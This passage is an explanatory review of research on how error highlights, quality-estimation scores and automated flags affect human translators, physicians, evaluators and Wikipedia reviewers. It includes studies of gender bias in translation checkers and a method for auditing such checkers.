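Highlights made by humans cut the MQM penalty from 174 points to 68 in Italian but raised it from 197 to 248 in Dutch. Highlights based on the system's uncertainty had the opposite effect, producing the worst edited result in Italian (287) and the best in Dutch (156). I can't be sure of this.

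With three translators in each condition, one careless or unusually thorough person could produce differences of this size. Still, the Italian figures show that more editing isn't always better. The translators with uncertainty highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without highlights, and their versions contained more than twice as many major errors.

Highlights showed their clearest benefit in helping translators correct 13 critical errors that the researchers had planted in the drafts before the experiment. For example, the researchers deleted the "no" from "no significant differences" and replaced the name of one enzyme with that of another. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of these errors. Those with human highlights corrected 63%, and those with either kind of automatic highlight corrected 60%.

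It is less clear that the highlights themselves caused the gain. The uncertainty highlights marked every planted error in both languages, yet translators left 40% of the errors uncorrected. The trained model marked only 62% of the errors, and translators who saw its highlights corrected just as many. Half of the translators without highlights restored the missing "no", compared with a third of those shown uncertainty highlights. Highlights may have made people generally more alert, but six translators per condition and 13 errors are too few to be sure.

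Most translators said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". The results on the planted errors suggest that some translators may have benefited without noticing. People are poor judges of whether a tool has influenced them, both when they think it has and when they think it hasn't.

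### Why human-made highlights helped so little

The highlights based on human consensus were meant to show how much highlighting could help if software were as good as people at finding errors. Their disappointing results suggest that accuracy isn't the only obstacle.

Even translators who saw these highlights changed only 37% of the marked text in Italian and 26% in Dutch, so most of it must have looked acceptable to them. Part of the reason is that a highlight can cover a whole word when only its ending is wrong. The consensus also included changes that two or three translators made out of preference, and a shared preference isn't necessarily an error. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the edits of a single translator from the consensus group scored only 0.53 for Italian and 0.55 for Dutch against the group's consensus. The trained model scored 0.16 and 0.19, and the system's uncertainty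 scored 0.23 and 0.31.

The human highlights also missed a lot. They marked 11 of the 13 planted errors in Dutch but only 5 in Italian. About half of the changes translators made while using them were in unmarked text. A careful translator therefore still had to read everything, and some translators said the missed errors led them to ignore the highlights and check each sentence as usual.

Finding an error may also take less time than fixing it. Sarti and colleagues suspect that highlights slowed translators down on medical texts because they had to check the marked terminology, while awkward phrases in social media posts were easy to fix. If so, a tool that proposes a correction might save more time than one that only marks a word.

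*TranslationCorrect* (2025) shows post-editors a language model's predicted errors as guided suggestions. *CHORUS* (2026) combines revision by language models with specialised software agents and a translator who oversees them. It notes that a model that repeatedly refines its own output can become more biased towards that output without outside feedback. A proposed correction, like a suggested verdict, also gives the translator less reason to think the sentence through.

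### How accurate would highlights have to be?

An earlier experiment had suggested that better highlights would solve the problem. Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, asked 16 professional translators and one student to post-edit 32 sentences translated from English into German. The highlights had four levels of accuracy, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. A real model produced the least accurate highlights, at 63.5%. The researchers simulated the others, at 75%, 85% and 95%, by adding errors to the correct labels.

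On a nine-point scale, participants rated the helpfulness of the four accuracy levels at 1.5, 3.25, 7 and 8. They worked faster with the more accurate highlights, and their translations came closer to a reference version. Shenoy and colleagues concluded that highlights need an F1 of at least 80% to be useful, although they inferred this from the jump between 75% and 85% and didn't test 80% itself.

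The experiment had no condition without highlights, so it shows that good highlights are better than bad ones but not whether they are better than none. The quality measure was also partly circular, because highlights based on the correct labels steered people towards the reference version, and the researchers then scored translations by their closeness to it. They acknowledge this and propose checking quality manually as the next step.

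A target of 80% may not be meaningful when experts disagree so much. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) compared the error marks of professional translators who regularly do MQM work and found an F1 of only 0.31 to 0.35 between them. Their measure is stricter because it compares individual characters and accounts for severity, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, highlights that match one expert's marks almost perfectly could look mostly wrong to another.

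### Readers who can't check the translation

Highlights and quality scores might matter more to people who can't read the translation. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 65 US physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions that Google Translate had translated into Chinese, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. Bilingual physicians had judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate.

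All 65 physicians first decided without help. Then 30 saw a label from quality estimation software, such as a statement that the translation kept most of the meaning. The other 35 saw a back-translation, the Chinese text translated back into English by the same system. The main measure, on a scale from −100 to 100, weighted each decision by the physician's confidence, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one.

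| Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quality label | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| Back-translation | 7.9 | 8.6 |

Only the improvement with quality labels was statistically significant. But physicians with back-translations were much better at stopping dangerous errors. For an instruction about antibiotic doses, 94% of them correctly withheld the translation, compared with 53% of those with labels. For a sentence saying that surgeons had drained the patient's knee, the figures were 91% and 37%.

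The labels explain much of this. Of the nine translations that carried at least a moderate clinical risk, the software gave only two its lowest label. It rated two others as fully consistent with the original and the remaining five as keeping most of the meaning. A physician who trusted the labels would have accepted several of these translations.

Back-translation may have made physicians stricter as well as more discerning. They did better than the label group on inadequate translations and worse on adequate ones, as would happen if they rejected translations more readily. That could still be worthwhile in a hospital, since withholding an adequate translation usually does less harm than giving a patient one with the wrong dose.

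Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether 20 Spanish translations of Covid-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Participants decided first without help and then with one of four kinds of feedback: error highlights, a short written assessment by a language model, a back-translation, or a table of questions and answers. The table listed questions about the English text and showed the answers from the original beside those from the back-translation, so that a mismatch would reveal an error.

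Highlights were the only kind of feedback that did not significantly improve decisions. They came from XCOMET-XXL, the trained model used in the Italian and Dutch experiment. The table of questions worked best, and participants also found it the least tiring. Highlights and written assessments led people to change their minds more often, including from right to wrong. The ranking is tentative because only about 18 people used each kind of feedback and the researchers had inserted the errors, but it fits the fact-checking result that people gained more from quotations than from a model's verdict. People who can't read Spanish get little from a highlighted Spanish word, but they can judge a mismatch between two English answers.

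### Evaluators who start from AI marks

Professional evaluators, who mark errors without correcting them, seem to benefit more from AI error marks than post-editors do. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had translators do error span annotation (ESA) on English-to-German translations in which a tool based on GPT-4 had already marked errors. The translators could delete, change or add marks before giving a score.

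| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score out of 100 | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Agreement between annotators' scores (correlation) | 0.38 | 0.53 |

Annotators who used the tool saved a little time and agreed with each other more. Their scores also agreed more closely with those of the independent WMT team, which had not used the tool. The agreement with the WMT team is better evidence of accuracy, because people who start from the same marks tend to reach the same score whether or not the marks are right.

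Zouhar and colleagues tested for automation bias by replacing part of some translations with nonsense, such as "squirrels are never", and leaving it unmarked. Translators shown AI marks elsewhere noticed 71% of these errors, compared with 56% for translators without marks. However, those with marks less often scored the garbled version below the intact one (76% against 86%). Nonsense is easier to spot than a fluent mistranslation, so translators may have missed subtler errors.

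When the tool marked no errors in a segment, translators added none in 88% of cases. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool misses little, and suggest skipping such segments to save money. But translators may have added nothing because they relied on the tool. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* found that a later version of the same tool missed many errors, so this explanation should be tested before anyone skips the segments. The tool also ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, as did the people it assisted, which could reflect a bias toward its own model's output.

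Riley and colleagues tested the opposite mistake, accepting a mark that is wrong. Their evaluators reviewed error marks without knowing whether the marks were their own, a colleague's or a machine's. They kept more than 80% of their own marks unchanged, about 65% of a colleague's and just under half of the machine's, so they did not accept marks automatically. They also marked many errors that had been missed, even in their own work, where they found 30% more in Chinese-to-English translations and 41% more in English-to-German ones. A second look is useful in itself, so an experiment that gives one only to the aided group will overstate the aid's contribution.

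In one document per language, the researchers then added false marks, labelling random words as major errors where no evaluator had found anything wrong. They expected evaluators to keep almost none. On average, evaluators left 13% of the false marks unchanged in the Chinese-to-English document and 25% in the English-to-German one. The medians were lower, at 9% and 13.5%, but one evaluator kept 79%.

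## Gender bias in translation and in the tools that check it

The false marks in that experiment fell on random words. A tool can also err consistently in one direction, and gender bias is the best-studied example.

The English sentence "the doctor has arrived" doesn't give the doctor's gender. An Italian translation must be either "il dottore è arrivato" or "la dottoressa è arrivata", with a different article, noun and participle. A translation system produces the wording that its training makes most likely, usually the masculine, partly because men speak more in the training texts. Women spoke only 30% of the sentences in Europarl, a widely used collection of European Parliament debates, according to figures cited in *Sesgos invisibles* (Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano, 2025). If a system always picks the more likely form, a 70% majority in its training texts can become nearly 100% in its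 output. Language models have the same problem. *ConGA* (2026) reports that TowerLLM, a language model for translation, and the older system mBART both produced too many masculine forms and too few feminine ones in Italian.

Whether a masculine translation is a mistake depends on the context. In "She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore", "she" settles the gender. In other texts, the gender is clear only from an earlier sentence, or only the client knows it. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues point out in *Assumed Identities* that when nothing settles the gender, both translations are acceptable, and bias shows only across many of them. Staliunaite, Cheng and Vlachos therefore argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* that a system should stay uncertain when the source is ambiguous. A masculine plural in Spanish isn't necessarily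 an error either, because the Royal Spanish Academy treats the masculine as the default for mixed groups.

### What it costs to correct

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured how much work the masculine default creates. They had 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students post-edit Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. The sentences came from three sources:

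- Wikipedia biographies in which the sentence gave the person's gender.
- Wikipedia biographies in which it didn't, mostly sentences that mentioned a profession.
- TED talks in which speakers referred to themselves without showing their gender.

Each set had 250 sentences. Participants were told which gender each person in a sentence should have and made only essential corrections. For every sentence, one participant produced a feminine version and another a masculine one, and each participant produced some of both. The table gives the total editing time in hours and minutes and the number of edits per 100 words.

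| Text and editors | Time: feminine | Time: masculine | Edits: feminine | Edits: masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender given, Italian | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| TED talks, Italian | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Gender open, Italian | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Gender open, Spanish | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| Gender open, German | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Gender open, Italian, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.2 | 1.8 |

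Even when the sentence gave the gender, feminine versions took 36% more time and 58% more editing than masculine ones. The gap was much larger when the gender was open. Savoldi and colleagues say the feminine versions of the ambiguous Italian biographies took around four times the effort, but their figures for the professionals are 2.8 times the time and 3 times the edits. Feminine versions did take about four times as long in German and among the students, who changed almost nothing except gendered words.

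The feminine version took longer because more sentences needed changing, not because the corrections were harder. In the ambiguous Italian biographies, professionals changed 243 of the 250 sentences to make them feminine and 70 to make them masculine. That works out to about 39 seconds per changed sentence in the feminine version and 49 in the masculine.

These times count an unchanged sentence as zero, although a translator still has to read it. This exaggerates the ratios, because far more masculine sentences needed no change. If reading and approving a sentence takes five seconds, the ratio for the ambiguous Italian biographies falls from 2.8 to about 2.2. The texts were also unusually dense in gendered words, as biographies and CVs are, so a contract or a manual would show a smaller difference. But participants already knew the right gender. In ordinary work, someone first has to notice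 that the gender might be wrong, and the experiment doesn't measure that effort.

Whether the translator is paid for the extra editing depends on the contract. Savoldi and colleagues calculated pay under two common arrangements for a 5,629-word text, using a full translation rate of €0.09 per word. If the agency pays a fixed 35% of that rate for post-editing, the translator earns €177.30 for either version and does the extra work unpaid. If the agency pays 40% when there are more than 10 edits per 100 words, the feminine version costs €202.63 and the client pays the difference.

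But even then, the extra pay doesn't make up for the extra time. Averaged over the three Italian sets that professionals edited, feminine versions took 78% more editing time for 14% more pay. The higher rate would apply only to the ambiguous biographies, because the other two sets needed about 8 edits per 100 words, which is below the cut-off. Savoldi and colleagues warn that such pay might also lead translators to make fewer corrections than the text needs.

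Automatic measures of bias would not have reliably revealed these differences in editing and time. One standard measure compares how closely the machine's output matches a feminine and a masculine reference translation. Its correlation was only −0.19 with the difference in editing and −0.18 with the difference in time.

### Checkers that mark feminine forms down

A quality estimation tool could catch wrong masculine forms before they reach a reader. In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested whether such tools treat the two genders alike. They used 11 tools to score professional translations in eight languages. Each translation had two versions that differed only in the gendered words. Seven tools were models trained to predict quality, including COMETKiwi and the XCOMET family that supplied highlights in the Italian and Dutch experiment. The other four were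 language models that gave a score out of 100.

When the English source didn't specify gender, the masculine and feminine translations should have scored the same, but most tools scored the masculine one significantly higher in most languages. The larger COMETKiwi models favoured it more than the smaller ones did, so a newer and larger tool isn't necessarily fairer.

In *FairQE*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with some of these tools and several newer ones. The table shows the percentage by which the feminine version's score fell below the masculine version's.

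| Tool | Spanish | French | Italian | Arabic | German | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi 22 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| COMETKiwi 23 XL | 6.0 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| MetricX 24 L | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| MetricX 24 XL | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4.1-mini | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Every figure shows a bias toward the masculine. The bias looks worst in the three Romance languages, but this may be due to the test sentences rather than the languages, because linguists wrote the Romance sentences specially for the test, while the others came from Wikipedia.

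When the English made the gender clear, Zaranis and colleagues counted how often a tool failed to give the translation with the correct gender the higher score. In some tests the sentence itself showed the gender, and in others only the previous sentence did. The tools don't normally read the previous sentence, so the researchers added it to the input, along with a machine translation of it for the trained models.

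| Tool | Gender in the sentence: all errors | Gender in the previous sentence: errors for women | Gender in the previous sentence: errors for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi 22 | 11% | 28% | 10% |
| COMETKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 19% | 8% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 8% | 30% | 9% |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 61% | 24% |

Within a single sentence, most tools made more errors for women than for men. The ratio ranged from 1.13 for Mistral 7B, a small language model, to 1.8 for XCOMET-XL, while COMETKiwi 23 XXL made slightly fewer errors for women. The ratios varied a lot by language (for XCOMET-XL, 3.0 in German and 1.0 in Arabic), but errors were so rare that a few sentences could change these ratios. The tools also made more errors for women when they scored Google Translate output instead of human translations.

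The gap between men and women was wide when the previous sentence gave the gender. Translating that sentence improved COMETKiwi 22's overall results and cut its errors for men from 32% to 10%, but its errors for women rose from 25% to 28%.

Another reason for GPT-4o's high figures is that it gave both versions the same score in 38% of cases, and the researchers counted ties as errors. Mistral 7B gave tied scores in 85% of cases. It had looked like one of the fairest tools on the ambiguous sentences, apparently because it could hardly distinguish the two versions.

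### What happens to the queue

Even a difference of two or three per cent in a score can determine whether a translation passes, because many good translations score close to the threshold. On ambiguous sentences in Italian, a threshold of 0.8 on COMETKiwi 23 XXL would pass 75% of masculine versions but only 63% of feminine ones.

Suppose an office uses this threshold to decide which sentences a post-editor sees. A document contains 1,000 sentences about women, but only its title page identifies them as women. The tool reads one sentence at a time. The machine translates 900 of the sentences incorrectly in the masculine and 100 correctly in the feminine.

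| | Wrong (masculine) | Right (feminine) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 225 | 37 | 262 |
| Passed | 675 | 63 | 738 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The tool's recall for gender errors is 25%, and its false positive rate is 37%. Of the 262 sentences it flagged, 86% contained a gender error, compared with 91% of the sentences it passed. Picking 262 sentences at random would have caught more errors, about 236. The post-editor spends time on correct feminine sentences, while three-quarters of the wrong masculine ones reach the reader without review.

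The percentages in this example come from careful human translations, and 0.8 is a typical cut-off for selecting training data, so an office's own figures would differ. The damage also depends on how the flag is used. A post-editor who must read every segment can still catch the 675, though the Dutch translators who saw highlights changed less of the unmarked text. If the software publishes whatever passes, no post-editor sees the 675 before publication.

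When the sentence gives the gender, the tools look better, and the best scored the right version above the wrong one in over 90% of cases. But in daily use a checker scores only one translation, so a wrong masculine form can pass even if it would score lower than the right feminine one.

### Tools that raise the question of gender

A tool can flag for the translator that the source leaves the gender open, instead of scoring the result. Fairslator does this for translations from English into German, French, Czech and Irish. It searches for ambiguities in the source, asks the user what the text means and rewrites the translation to match. Its developer, Michal Měchura, describes it in the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)*, held at the European Association for Machine Translation's conference. He calls the current version a proof of concept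 and plans a new one that prepares rewrites for the user to accept or reject with one click. Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple have also introduced features that rewrite translations into another gender or form of address.

No controlled experiment appears to have tested such flags with professional translators, so it is not known how many flags translators would find useful, how many wrong genders they would correct, or how many errors they would miss elsewhere. No precision or recall figures are available for these tools in professional use.

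The closest evidence is about translators who weren't shown flags. Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano studied 29 professionals who post-edited Spanish translations of European Medicines Agency texts, including DeepL output that put professions in the masculine. Some groups of translators left biased forms in more often than others, and the researchers recommend specific training. A sample of 29 is weak evidence about which translators need it, but the study suggests that professionals won't reliably correct the masculine default unprompted.

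Language models might supply the flags. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) tested them on a related task, deciding whether a translation was gendered or neutral, using 1,000 examples that people had labelled. A translation counted as neutral only if every mention of a person was neutral. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time, ranging from 89% in German and Greek to 96% in Spanish. The open model Qwen 2.5 72B was right 85% of the time.

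GPT-4o's F1, averaged over the two labels, was 0.87. With 92% accuracy, this implies an F1 of about 0.79 for the rarer label and 0.95 for the more common one. If precision and recall were equal, about one in five uses of the rarer label would be wrong, but the published averages don't show whether they were. The task is also easier than the one a translator needs help with, because a model can label "la dottoressa" as feminine without any information about whether the doctor is a woman.

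### Offering both forms, asking, or avoiding gender

Ready-made alternatives should save time, because most of the extra work in the post-editing experiment consisted of repeating the same simple correction. An ambiguous Italian sentence contained 2.4 gendered words on average, and one click could change them all. This might save much of the 39 seconds per sentence, though nobody has measured it. The order of the alternatives could matter, because people in the experiment that showed a model's two most likely answers tended to fixate on the first. A tool that always lists the masculine form first might therefore preserve the default it was meant to remove.

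An alternative is useful only if someone knows which form is right. Often the client does, and asking takes little time when one answer covers a whole document, such as a biography of one person. If a tool prompted translators at every sentence, they would soon start clicking past the prompts. Asking doesn't help with a job advertisement or a general instruction to "the patient", because neither refers to a particular person.

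Neutral wording avoids choosing a gender, but checkers penalise it too. Most of the tools that Zaranis and colleagues tested scored neutral translations lower than gendered ones, even though the English gave no gender. In Jang and colleagues' comparison, COMETKiwi 22 scored neutral versions about 3% lower in German, Spanish and Italian. Bias may not explain all of this gap. Neutral versions often reword the sentence instead of changing a few endings, so they differ from gendered ones in more than gender, and some neutral phrases are clumsy.

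Lardelli, in *Gender-fair language in translation and post-editing*, found that newly invented pronouns and endings made the work feel harder for translators and made them less successful at using gender-fair language. Participants preferred to combine neutral rewording with inclusive forms. *Faster, but not less demanding* (2025) adds that research on neutral wording overlooks people whose gender is specific but neither masculine nor feminine. For them, the translator again has to ask the client which form to use.

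*FairTranslate* (2025) tested four language models on translating English into French. They did best on masculine versions, worse on feminine ones and worst on inclusive ones. More detailed instructions about inclusive language improved the inclusive translations but tended to make the masculine and feminine ones worse. An office that adds such instructions to every job would therefore risk worse translations of texts where the gender is known.

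### Auditing the checker with matched pairs

An office can test its own checker the way Zaranis and colleagues did. It takes sentences from its usual work that leave the gender open, has a translator write a masculine and a feminine version of each, and runs both through the checker at the threshold it normally uses. Only pairs in which one version passes and the other fails can reveal bias at that threshold.

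Suppose a checker passes only the masculine version in 30 of 200 pairs and only the feminine version in 6. The pass rates then differ by 12 points, as in the Italian example. An unbiased checker would split the 36 pairs about evenly, and would favour the masculine by 30 to 6 or more in fewer than one in 10,000 audits. Two hundred pairs are therefore enough to detect a bias of this size, and a translator could write them in a few days.

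The audit also needs sentences in which the gender is known. Otherwise, a checker that ignores gender, like Mistral 7B, could score well. The office should count how many translations with the wrong gender pass, separately for women and men, and include cases where the gender appears only in an earlier sentence.

Jang and colleagues build a similar test into the checker itself. FairQE uses a language model to find the gendered words in a translation and write versions in the other genders, and an ordinary quality estimation tool then scores them all. The more the scores differ, the more weight FairQE gives to a second score from the language model, which has instructions to ignore differences that the source doesn't justify. For an ambiguous sentence, let *b* be the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The second score's weight is:

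*w* = 5*b* / (1 + 5*b*)

If the masculine version scores 0.85 and the feminine 0.80, *b* is 0.05, so the language model's score gets a weight of 0.2 and the ordinary tool's score gets a weight of 0.8. If the two versions score the same, only the ordinary tool's score counts.

With COMETKiwi 22 as the ordinary tool, FairQE reduced the feminine shortfall in Italian from 2.1% to 0.8%. When the English gave the gender, the share of Hindi pairs in which the correct version scored higher rose from 55% to 74%. With MetricX 24 L, the same share in Arabic rose from 34% to 56%, still little better than chance. Neutral versions still scored slightly below gendered ones in all three languages tested. The gender tests used only sentences chosen for their gendered words, so they don't show how often FairQE would find a problem where there is none. No translators took part in the tests.

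Fairer scores may not produce fairer translations. Zaranis and colleagues used TowerInstruct, a translation model, to generate 50 versions of each ambiguous sentence, then selected the best with a quality estimation tool. Without this selection step, masculine matches exceeded feminine ones by 45.7 points on their scale. Selecting with COMETKiwi 22 widened the gap to 46.8, while selecting with COMETKiwi 23 XXL narrowed it to 43.5, even though the XXL model had favored masculine forms more strongly in the matched pairs. Both changes are small, but an office that audits its checker should also count the masculine and feminine forms in the translations it delivers.

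## Wikipedia's flags: a natural experiment

Wikipedia reviewers see flags during their ordinary work, and the site keeps a public record of what they do next. Anyone can edit an article or undo an edit by restoring an earlier version, which Wikipedians call reverting. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) used these records to measure how flags changed reviewers' decisions in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020.

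The flags came from ORES, a system whose models scored each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be damaging. If an edit's score passed a threshold, reviewers who had switched the feature on saw a coloured dot beside it in the list of recent changes. Yellow meant "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". Only orange and red appeared by default.

The same list also gives reviewers some information about each editor. Unregistered editors appear as an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. A registered editor's name appears in red if the editor has no user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile. One handbook advises people looking for vandalism to "consider the source". Doing so saves time because newcomers do more damage on average, but it can lead reviewers to reject newcomers' good edits and overlook bad ones by established editors.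 TeBlunthuis and colleagues asked whether flags reduce or increase this bias.

### Edits on either side of a threshold

An edit that scores just above a threshold is almost the same as one that scores just below, but only the first gets a flag. If the share of reverted edits jumps at the threshold, the flag is the likely cause. Researchers call this method regression discontinuity. It works here because the thresholds were arbitrary and editors could hardly control which side of a threshold their edits fell on. Comparing all flagged edits with all unflagged ones would show little about the flags' effect, since flagged edits are worse on average and reviewers would revert more of them anyway.

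TeBlunthuis and colleagues used edits with scores within 0.03 of a threshold and left out edits made by bots. They counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours. Let *d* be the edit's score minus the threshold, and let *F* be 1 if the edit has a flag and 0 if it doesn't. Their model is:

log-odds of a revert = *k* + *b*₁ · *d* + *τ* · *F* + *b*₂ · *d* · *F*

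The constant *k* differs between language editions, and the two *b* terms let the revert rate rise with the score at a different slope on each side of the threshold. At the threshold, *d* is 0, so the flag's effect is *τ*. For "maybe damaging", *τ* was 1.23, which means the flag multiplied the odds of a revert by about 3.4. The table gives the model's estimates for English Wikipedia, with 95% ranges, and the number of edits near each threshold in all 23 editions.

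| Flag | Edits near the threshold | Reverted, just below | Reverted, just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 14.2 million | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Likely damaging | 2.3 million | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 0.4 million | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% |

These coloured dots had very large effects on whether edits were reverted. An orange flag nearly doubled an edit's chance of being reverted, from about 25% to 47%, and a yellow flag roughly tripled it, from about 6% to 17%. The red flag's effect, from about 73% to 80%, was smaller and less certain. Bots in some editions automatically reverted edits above the red flag's threshold, so some of that increase may not have come from reviewers.

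The method cannot show whether the flags increased the total number of reverts. If reviewers spent more time on flagged edits, they may have spent less than before on edits just below the threshold, which would widen the jump even if the total did not rise. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare revert rates before and after the flags were introduced, but the rates varied too much over time for a useful answer.

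### Registered and unregistered editors

Flags affected some editors more than others. The table again gives average estimates. The last two rows cover registered editors only.

| Flag | Who made the edit | Reverted, just below | Reverted, just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered editor | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered editor | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered editor | 33.5% | 50.2% |
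| Likely damaging | Registered editor | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

At "likely damaging", the gap between unregistered and registered editors fell from 18 points to about 6. It narrowed because reviewers reverted many more edits by registered editors. They also reverted more edits by unregistered editors, who were therefore no better off. The change will seem fairer to someone who thinks reviewers had been too lenient with registered editors than to someone who thinks they had been too hard on unregistered ones.

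The pattern reversed at "very likely damaging", where a flag multiplied the odds of a revert by 1.43 to 1.62 for unregistered editors and by 1.11 to 1.49 for registered ones. Bots may account for some of the increase.

User pages are a clearer exception. At the lowest threshold, the gap between registered editors without a user page and those with one grew from under 2 points to nearly 11. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that reviewers may never have been especially suspicious of a missing user page, so there was little unfairness for a flag to correct. A flag may also replace some clues and reinforce others, so that a yellow dot beside a red name looks worse than either would alone. The researchers found no clear difference at the higher thresholds, but editors with user pages made only about 1% of the edits near "likely damaging" and even fewer near "very likely damaging".

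The effect sizes at "maybe damaging" need some caution. The revert rate rose by more than 11 points for all editors together, but by only about 6 points for unregistered editors and 10 for registered ones. The overall rate can't rise by more than the rate in both groups unless the mix of editors changes at the threshold, which would mean that edits on the two sides weren't alike. Alternatively, the separate statistical models may fit the data differently. The figures for "likely damaging" don't have this problem and are a safer guide.

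A more basic problem with calling the narrower gap fair is that ORES was itself biased against unregistered editors. An unregistered editor's edit was on average less damaging than a registered editor's edit with the same score, so equal revert rates at the same score would still be too harsh on unregistered editors. Unregistered editors also made about 87% of the edits near the "likely damaging" threshold. If the estimates in the table held across all the editions, roughly four in five of the extra reverts at that threshold would have been of their edits.

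### Reverts that a third person undid

More reverts are an improvement only if the edits deserved to be reverted. TeBlunthuis and colleagues had no reference judgement for millions of edits, so they counted a revert as controversial if someone other than the original editor or the reverter later undid it.

For unregistered editors, the share of reverts that a third person undid fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at "very likely damaging". The first result is shaky because the range for the change in percentage points includes a small rise, although the range for the change in odds doesn't. For editors without user pages, there was no detectable change at any threshold.

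TeBlunthuis and colleagues take the fall as evidence that flags lower the false positive rate, but their measure is a share of reverts, while the false positive rate is a share of acceptable edits. The two can move in opposite directions when the number of reverts changes, as it did here:

| Of 1,000 edits by unregistered editors near "likely damaging" | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Reverted | 335 | 502 |
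| Reverted, then restored by a third person | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Restored, as a share of reverts | 3.08% | 2.81% |

About the same number of the 1,000 edits should be acceptable on either side of the threshold. If restored edits are a fair sample of mistakes, reviewers wrongly reverted over a third more acceptable edits when they saw a flag. Precision, the share of reverts that were right, still improved slightly. The 167 extra reverts led to only about 4 extra restorations, or 2.3%, so they were no more controversial than the reverts that would have happened anyway.

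All of these figures undercount mistakes. A wrong revert counts only if a third person notices it and restores the edit, which may never happen on a little-read article. It doesn't count if the newcomer who made the edit gives up and leaves, or restores it without help. The count also depends on whose objections are included. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Baseline*, an entry on the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, other active editors contested about 3–5% of patrollers' reverts in 2022. The figure rose to 8–10% when it included objections from everyone, including the people whose edits had been reverted.

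The third person may also have seen the flag, so the undercount may differ between the two sides of the threshold, which would distort the comparison. Suppose third parties catch one in five wrong reverts when the edit has no flag, and one in six when it has one. The true share of wrong reverts would then have risen from 15.4% to 16.9%, even though the measured share fell.

### More attention or less judgement

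A flag could raise the revert rate by leading someone to look at an edit that would otherwise have gone unread, or by persuading a reviewer to revert an edit they would otherwise have left alone. The revert rate is the share of edits that someone examines multiplied by the share of examined edits that they revert. Wikipedia's records show only the product, so nobody knows how often a reviewer read an edit and decided to leave it.

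The figures show what each explanation would require. If reviewers examine every edit flagged as "likely damaging" and judge flagged and unflagged edits by the same standard, the observed rates imply that they examined about 67% of the unflagged edits by unregistered editors near that threshold, but only 35% of those by registered editors. This is believable, and critics of Wikipedia's patrolling describe this kind of unequal scrutiny. If reviewers instead examine every edit, flagged or not, then the flag alone raised the revert rate for nearly identical edits by registered editors from 15.5% to 44.5%, which would be a severe loss of independent judgement.

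Attention probably explains a good part of the jump in reverts. People edit around 16 Wikipedia pages per second, so reviewers can't examine everything. The extra reverts were also no more controversial than the others, although that measure is weak. But a lower cut-off for flagged edits (the criterion shift discussed earlier) would produce the same kind of jump, and the data don't rule it out.

Some shift would even be sensible, since flagged edits are worse on average, but a reviewer who sees only the dot can't know that an edit barely crossed the threshold. Its author is therefore judged partly by the worse edits in the same band, while someone who made an almost identical edit just below the threshold is not flagged. TeBlunthuis and colleagues question whether thresholds are a fair way to trigger flags. They point to Huggle, a Wikipedia tool that sorts edits by how likely they are to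 be vandalism, so that reviewers start with the worst.

A blind review could separate the two explanations. Experienced editors could judge a sample of reverted edits from just above and just below each threshold, without seeing the flag or the editor's name. If flags mainly drew attention to overlooked damage, the reviewers should approve about the same share of reverts on both sides. If editors relied on flags instead of their own judgement, the reviewers should reject a larger share of reverts above the threshold than below it. Volunteers who labelled edits to train ORES used an interface that hid who had made them, so much of the software needed for this review exists.

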